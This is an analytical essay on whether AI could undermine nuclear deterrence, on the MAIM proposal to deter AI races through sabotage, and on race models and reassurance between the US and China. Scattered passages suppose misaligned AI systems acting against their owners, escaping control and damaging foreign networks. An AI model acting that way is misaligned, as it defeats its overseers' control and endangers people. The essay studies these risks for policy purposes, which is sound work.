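AI is better suited to finding missile launchers on roads, because satellites already collect more images than analysts can examine. It could greatly shrink the area an attacker has to bombard. But Lalwani lists cheap countermeasures, such as decoy vehicles and netting over roads, that don't require the defender to match the attacker's AI. Rehman adds that AI would also help the defender, who could use it to splice fake imagery into a satellite feed or steer drones that imitate a missile submarine.

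The attacker also has to destroy all of its rival's nuclear forces at once. Suppose the rival has 6 submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of finding and destroying each one. If the chances are independent, it destroys all 106 only about 34 percent of the time. To have a 99 percent chance of destroying them all, it would need about a 99.99 percent chance against each.

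In reality the chances wouldn't be independent. One very good sensor might find everything, or one unnoticed type of decoy might ruin the whole attack. Fearon stresses that the attacker can't rehearse the strike under real conditions, so it could hardly tell which to expect. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, goes further and argues that some of the problems are intractable for any computer. Winter-Levy wasn't sure he would go that far, but the argument against a first strike doesn't depend on Geist's claim, because a president would still have to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons relying on an untested system.

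Some American planners would accept a first strike that was only partly successful, since losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Winter-Levy noted that how much damage is unacceptable is a political question that can't be resolved with better technology. AI might therefore make a first strike more tempting in a desperate crisis while leaving it very dangerous.

### Cutting off the order to retaliate

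Lalwani counts more than 150 parts in the American nuclear command system, including radars, satellites, bunkers and aircraft. AI wouldn't help much against a bunker 700 metres underground, which is hard to destroy even if the attacker knows where it is. Cyberattack is the most plausible way to disable the system, and also the hardest to judge from outside. Goldstein and Salib point out that nobody can hack the weapons directly, because they are not networked, though the systems that carry launch orders may be more exposed.

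An intruder would probably need to stay inside those systems for a long time, and if the other side noticed, it might take the intrusion for the start of an attack. Fearon adds that the damage would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. A cyberattack could give the attacker some time to do that.

States have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a letter in which the prime minister may have ordered the commander to retaliate if the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a semi-automatic system, Perimeter, to ensure retaliation even if its leaders were dead, and Russia reportedly still maintains it.

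### Shooting down what is left

Intercepting a missile has so far cost more than building one. Pimpale gives the example of a $1 million missile and a $10 million interceptor. If AI cut the leading state's cost per interceptor to $100,000 while the lagging state still paid $1 million per missile, defence would become cheaper than attack.

His evidence, the accounts of the rocket companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, doesn't support a fall that large. The companies spend 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development and another 21 to 22 percent on overheads such as finance, legal work and sales. If AI did all of that work for free, 31 to 51 percent of the spending would remain, so rockets would be two or three times cheaper, not a hundred times. Even the tenfold fall that Pimpale forecasts would require production costs to drop by roughly two-thirds to four-fifths as well.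 Part of that drop is possible, because production costs include engineers' time and expensive specialised parts. But a state that builds tens of thousands of interceptors already spreads its research costs over all of them, so AI could save less on each one.

The defender doesn't know where a launch will come from, so the shield also needs enough interceptors in orbit to cover the whole planet. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay that assumes rapid AI progress, estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors to reliably destroy one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile. If 22 such missiles survived a first strike and launched together from one area, stopping them would take about 35,000. Pimpale imagines tens of thousands of interceptors, so a shield that could stop the missiles left after a very successful first strike is conceivable. But modern missiles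 that burn their fuel faster would require many times more interceptors, and a rival would have years to watch the shield being built.

The rival could also stop relying on missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because of American missile defence. Fearon suggests that a desperate state could smuggle bombs into the leader's territory in advance, as traffickers do with drugs. He seems sceptical that superintelligence would detect any such attempt.

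### Which rivals would have time to adapt

Winter-Levy argues that the value of a lead in AI depends on whether AI turns into military advantage faster than threatened states can adapt. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers a hypothetical in which the United States acquired fully developed intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers. The temptation to strike first would have been strong. In reality, the missiles were developed in stages, and each side had time to respond. A sudden jump in AI could create a similar period of vulnerability, though Winter-Levy expects politics and bureaucracy to slow the leader down even then. Rehman thinks any decisive lead in the contest between hiding forces and finding them may be brief and hard to recognise while it lasts.

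The same essay concludes that the United States probably couldn't defeat China's deterrent, because China has its own AI industry that could help protect its forces. It is more pessimistic about Russia and the smaller nuclear powers, predicting that they will fall so far behind economically that they eventually collapse, as the Soviet Union did without a military defeat, or become vassals. The smaller arsenals are easier to destroy, but economic weakness alone has not made North Korea obedient, even though the combined economy of the United States and South Korea is, by Winter-Levy's count, about a thousand times the size of North Korea's.

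A lead in AI could be very valuable without being decisive. Goldstein and Salib point out that nuclear weapons protect a state's own territory much better than they protect its interests elsewhere, and an AI superpower might win proxy wars at will. They think that if the United States lost the race, it would lose "the power to police the globe" but could still defend itself.

### The danger of merely fearing it

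A state may take dangerous precautions merely because it fears losing its deterrent. Goldstein and Salib write that such a state could let more people order a launch, in case AI-guided drones kill the president, or build systems that fire automatically. A weaker state could even threaten to set off a hidden stockpile on its own soil, which no missile defence could prevent and which might cause a nuclear winter. These measures would all help to preserve deterrence, but they would also make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely. Simpler precautions carry risks too. Winter-Levy mentioned that mobile launchers are harder to hit if they drive faster, but also more likely to crash.

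Pimpale expects such changes to begin before anyone finishes building the new weapons. Governments would enlarge their arsenals, rely more on launching at the first warning, and target each other's satellites and chip industries. Even if sceptics such as Fearon are right about the technology, governments might not believe them and could still react this way. Rendall and colleagues argue that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to use their weapons in a crisis.

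Rendall and colleagues add that states have fought preventive wars when they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. They see reasons to doubt that this would happen over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and both of the leading countries in AI have nuclear weapons. But those reasons would weaken if one country's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. The United States accepted some risk of nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think either country might accept such a risk to stop a rival from getting that far ahead.

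## Can the threat of sabotage deter a race to superintelligence?

If a state expects its rivals to fight rather than let it get far ahead in AI, it may decide not to try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang built their March 2025 proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) on this idea. They reason that a rival's superintelligence project threatens a state's survival because the rival may dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the system, and the system may endanger everyone if it doesn't. A threatened state would therefore rather disrupt the project than wait. It could start with covert interference, escalate to open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres, and finally attack targets unrelated to AI.

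Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation is already emerging, and they want governments to make it safer by agreeing on an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly severe responses, so that a rival could back down early. Governments would also build data centres away from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people. They would discuss which projects they find threatening and accept inspections, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs chatbots. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes MAIM as a way to get through some years until states can set up a more verifiable arrangement.

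### The claims behind the proposal

The argument is easier to judge in the form given by Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.) He assumes for simplicity that the United States is ahead and China is the one threatening sabotage, and divides the argument into three claims:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
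- If so, China will take action that delays American AI development by at least six months.
- The United States will then back down rather than risk a world war.

Delaney gives these claims probabilities of about 70, 60 and 60 percent, each assuming that the ones before it are true. Multiplying them gives about a 25 percent chance that sabotage or the threat of it will substantially slow AI development. He separates this prediction from the recommendation that governments try to bring about such a standoff. The case for that recommendation depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe, and how one feels about sharing the future with China.

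His odds also imply about a 17 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down. Anyone who wants to encourage MAIM has to weigh that risk against the 25 percent chance.

The claim about China's expectations depends on what Chinese leaders believe, so it could be true even if superintelligence could never overcome a nuclear deterrent. Still, Delaney's 70 percent may be too high. Michael Mazarr of RAND writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that most reports on official Chinese thinking agree that Chinese experts see no moment of profound disadvantage approaching. They regard the competition as gradual and think that using AI matters as much as having the best model. China might also expect to catch up by stealing American models, in which case it would have little reason to start a fight.

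### Punishment and prevention

MAIM's name deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), but the two threats work differently.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Destroying the attacker's society | Disrupting the rival's AI project, with wider attacks if that fails |
| Timing | After a nuclear attack | Before the rival gains dominance |
| Trigger | A nuclear strike | A judgement that an AI project has become too dangerous |
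| Visibility of the trigger | Usually clear, despite some false alarms | Often unclear, even to the project's own developers |
| Target's recovery | Hardly possible | Possible, perhaps within months |

The most important difference is timing. MAD threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens preventive action. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, because MAD kept the peace by making a first strike useless, while MAIM depends on first strikes being useful.

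In one respect, this makes MAIM's threat easier to believe. A state that has lost its cities gains little by destroying the enemy's, but a saboteur can still prevent the harm it fears. However, the saboteur still has cities to lose, and the target still has nuclear forces to retaliate with. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so its case is weak evidence of what China would dare to do to the United States.

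In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make MAD work, including a clear red line, visible attacks, known attackers and retaliation that almost certainly succeeds. They find that MAIM lacks some of these features and doubt that it has the rest. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong standard for MAIM, because sabotage can stop a project even if nobody learns who did it, and a developer who expects sabotage may be deterred without knowing where it will come from.

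That is a fair answer about stopping a single project. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want early, limited attacks to serve as a warning to a rival that it has crossed a line. An attack can't serve as a warning if the rival mistakes it for an accident or blames somebody else.

### Seeing a rival's progress

In 1949 American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the first Soviet atomic test within a week, but that was too late for a state that wanted to prevent the Soviet bomb. MAIM requires a warning before a project succeeds, and superintelligence may arrive without any single event as distinctive as a nuclear explosion. Rehman, writing for the Modern War Institute, considers this one of the most obvious limits of the nuclear analogy.

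In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold warns that the chips and data centres a spy agency can count may be a poor guide to AI progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that cost much less to develop than leading American ones. Arnold worries that the United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and attack for no reason, or might miss a new model design and fail to act. If missing a breakthrough means permanent subjugation, a frightened government will prefer to attack too early. Its rival knows this, and so has a reason to strike first.

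Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human help. They say that in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise red lines. For example, American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and nobody seems willing to test how destructive it would have to be.

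The comparison with cyberattacks is limited because their effects are easier to see than AI progress. A government may not know how bad a blackout has to be before it provokes a nuclear response, but everyone can see the blackout. Foreign governments have a much harder time telling how much of a company's research its AI systems are doing.

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis argues that a model that is better at ordinary programming is probably also better at AI research, so companies can move toward fully automating that research in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Developers also can't fully predict a new model's abilities, which may keep growing after training as people find better ways to use it. If the developers don't know how close they are, a foreign government is unlikely to know better.

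Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand them. Abecassis calls this circular, since a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out its threat. The state could threaten other targets until its rival let inspectors in, but that looks much more like blackmail. Abecassis would rather draw the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power that frontier AI needs. Chip factories and large data centres are much easier to monitor than a recursion, but such a line would delay many of AI's benefits.

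### Whether sabotage would stop the project

If a saboteur damages a model during training, the developers can restore an earlier copy. Attacks on hardware may also fall short. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed AI development but never stopped it. Mazarr, restating a critique he wrote with Rehman and Karl Mueller, adds that neither country can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

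Hendrycks and Khoja answer that AI projects are easier to sabotage than this suggests. The most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. Protecting these data centres would take time and money that a racing state would rather spend on research.

A delay may also be enough. A leader three months ahead would lose its lead if sabotage set it back six months and its rival kept working. But China could hardly expect the United States to accept a slowdown while China kept working. Delaney thinks that a China worried enough to attack would probably agree to limit its own AI development too.

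Even effective sabotage may not deter a state from racing. Rehman and his co-authors, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out that stopping voluntarily leaves a state about as badly off as being attacked, since it loses the project either way. Suppose a project costs 1 and success is worth 100. If losing the project is the only penalty, racing is worthwhile unless the chance of successful sabotage is above 99 percent. If successful sabotage also brings further damage worth 100, a chance of about 50 percent is enough to deter the state.

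Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race, because the state would have to spend money on protection, which would reveal its intentions. Its rivals could then "justifiably consider sober next steps", which presumably include more damaging attacks. Abecassis also looks beyond sabotage, arguing that it is too weak alone and that MAIM would have to threaten wider punishment. That makes the threat stronger but also makes a major war more likely.

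### Escalation between nuclear powers

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that China would risk sabotaging American AI projects. The American nuclear posture review of 2018 suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and a missile strike on an American data centre would be even more provocative. Chinese leaders might prefer to risk American domination rather than nuclear war. The United States could also deter the sabotage that MAIM relies on by promising severe retaliation in advance.

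Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race. They argue that a state fearing for its survival may attack with or without a doctrine, and that agreed steps and better information should make the attack less likely to escalate. They also regard a bid for total dominance as the aggression and sabotage as self-defence.

Abandoning MAIM would not remove the motive for preventive war. But the doctrine could make such a war more likely if it led each government to prepare attacks and to see restraint as weakness. Mazarr and his co-authors feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which both sides study each other's projects with near-paranoia.

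Jervis argues that the defender's greater resolve settles crises, but this is little help here because both sides would think they were the defender. China would see itself as defending the balance of power, and the United States as defending its territory. Each might expect the other to give way.

### Why waiting may not buy safety

Fear of a catastrophe helps to restrain nuclear powers, so it might seem that fear of catastrophic AI would restrain AI developers. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it may not. He starts with a state considering a nuclear first strike. Let V be the value of winning, I the cost of the attempt, D the damage if the attempt fails, and π the chance of disarming the rival before it can retaliate. If waiting is worth zero, the state gains from attacking only when V exceeds

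V* = (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

If I = 1 and D = 100, a strike with a 10 percent chance of disarming the rival is justified only if victory is worth more than 910. If the chance is 90 percent, the threshold falls to about 12. A larger D raises the threshold, as deterrence requires.

In Tan's model of an AI race, π is instead the chance that the AI is aligned, meaning that it does what its developers intend. If it is aligned, the loser receives a share S of the prize. If it isn't, both sides suffer D, whichever side deployed it. A state prefers deploying first to letting its rival do so when V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), a threshold that does not depend on D. If the winner takes everything (S = 0), the threshold is only 10 when π is 10 percent and about 1.1 when π is 90 percent.

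Suppose the AI has an even chance of being aligned and the prize is worth 50. A state that deploys first expects 25 from the prize, minus 50 for the risk of catastrophe and 1 for the investment, or −26 overall. If it waits and its rival deploys an equally risky system, it expects −50. So it deploys, although both states would be better off if neither did. Tan calls the range of values where this happens the "suicide region".

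The loser may well keep part of the prize, since its nuclear weapons could still protect its territory. This changes the model's results less than one might expect. In the same example, giving the loser 40 percent of the prize raises the threshold from 2 to 10. The loser would need about 49.5 percent before the race stopped pushing the two states to deploy earlier than is best for them jointly.

The result depends much more on the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway. If each state would wait as long as the other did, waiting would be worth zero, which both would prefer to −26. Tan acknowledges that an earlier RAND model, in which states choose before the race is under way, allows stable cooperation when the risk exceeds the advantage of going first. The nuclear formula similarly depends on the assumption that waiting is safe because a deterred rival also waits. A state convinced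 that missiles were about to arrive would not find waiting safe either.

MAIM is meant to change this calculation. In Tan's model a state cannot stop its rival, but if it could do so through sabotage, waiting would be less dangerous. Sabotage also harms only the racing state, so that harm would not drop out of the comparison as D does. Tan proposes a gentler penalty of this kind, in which developers put up money in advance and lose it if they deploy a system without independent safety certification.

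### A danger that both sides share

Unlike a stored warhead, which is very unlikely to launch itself, an advanced AI system might act against its owner's wishes. A rival with no hostile plans could therefore still endanger a state. Hendrycks and Khoja think even allies would have reason to worry about a recursion, because humans would supervise very little of the work.

A shared danger gives both governments a reason to slow down together, but it can also make them race harder if each trusts its own AI more than its rival's. Suppose a state thinks its own AI has a 50 percent chance of being aligned and its rival's only 40 percent. If D, the loss from a misaligned AI, is 100, going first seems to avoid an expected loss of 10. In Tan's model, that is enough to justify deployment even if the prize is worth nothing. An AI accident that made both governments more afraid could therefore speed up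 the race.

Monitoring might help by showing each side that the other isn't about to deploy. Tan expects this to work well while both are far from the goal. But a lagging state that saw its rival about to succeed might rush out an unsafe system of its own. He therefore thinks monitoring should come with an agreement to share the benefits.

### Reassurance instead of threats

A leading state could also try to convince its rivals that it would not destroy them if it won the race. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might do this and concludes that it would be difficult. A state that would suffer for breaking a promise today may face few consequences for breaking it once it dominates the world, and a later government may not share the intentions of the one that made the promise. Spending money to prove good faith doesn't work well either, because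 an aggressive state would gladly do the same to avoid being attacked before it had won.

They suggest that American developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. In principle, AI systems that always refused to help overthrow foreign governments would make the promise very hard to break. But developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and a rival would also need to know that there were no secret models without the restriction. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about partial reassurance, since China would only need enough confidence in American restraint to think a preventive war not worth its risks. These measures wouldn't reassure China about an AI that escaped American control.

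Researchers at RAND combine reassurance with protection. Mazarr proposes that both countries formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects, and that they disperse and harden their own. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw on what stabilised the nuclear rivalry and likewise want to deter conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient.

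This is nearly the opposite of MAIM, under which states would leave their AI projects open to attack. Both sides can appeal to nuclear history because MAD requires vulnerable cities and protected missiles, and a data centre could be compared to either. If AI advances gradually, as Mazarr expects, protecting data centres makes them less tempting to attack, but if recursive self-improvement could bring sudden dominance, a rival may see the same protection as preparation to seek it.

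In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments took a small step towards reassurance by agreeing to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The American announcement calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but only because President Trump prefers that name for AI in general. According to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), Xi Jinping said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity.

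The announced terms include no limits on AI development and no inspections. Patell and Guest consider diplomatic assurances weak evidence of how a state would use overwhelming power, but they think regular talks can show whether its aims are changing and prepare for stronger commitments. The incident channel could be useful sooner. If an American AI system got out of control and damaged Chinese networks, Washington could use the channel to tell Beijing that it had not ordered an attack, though Beijing might not believe it.
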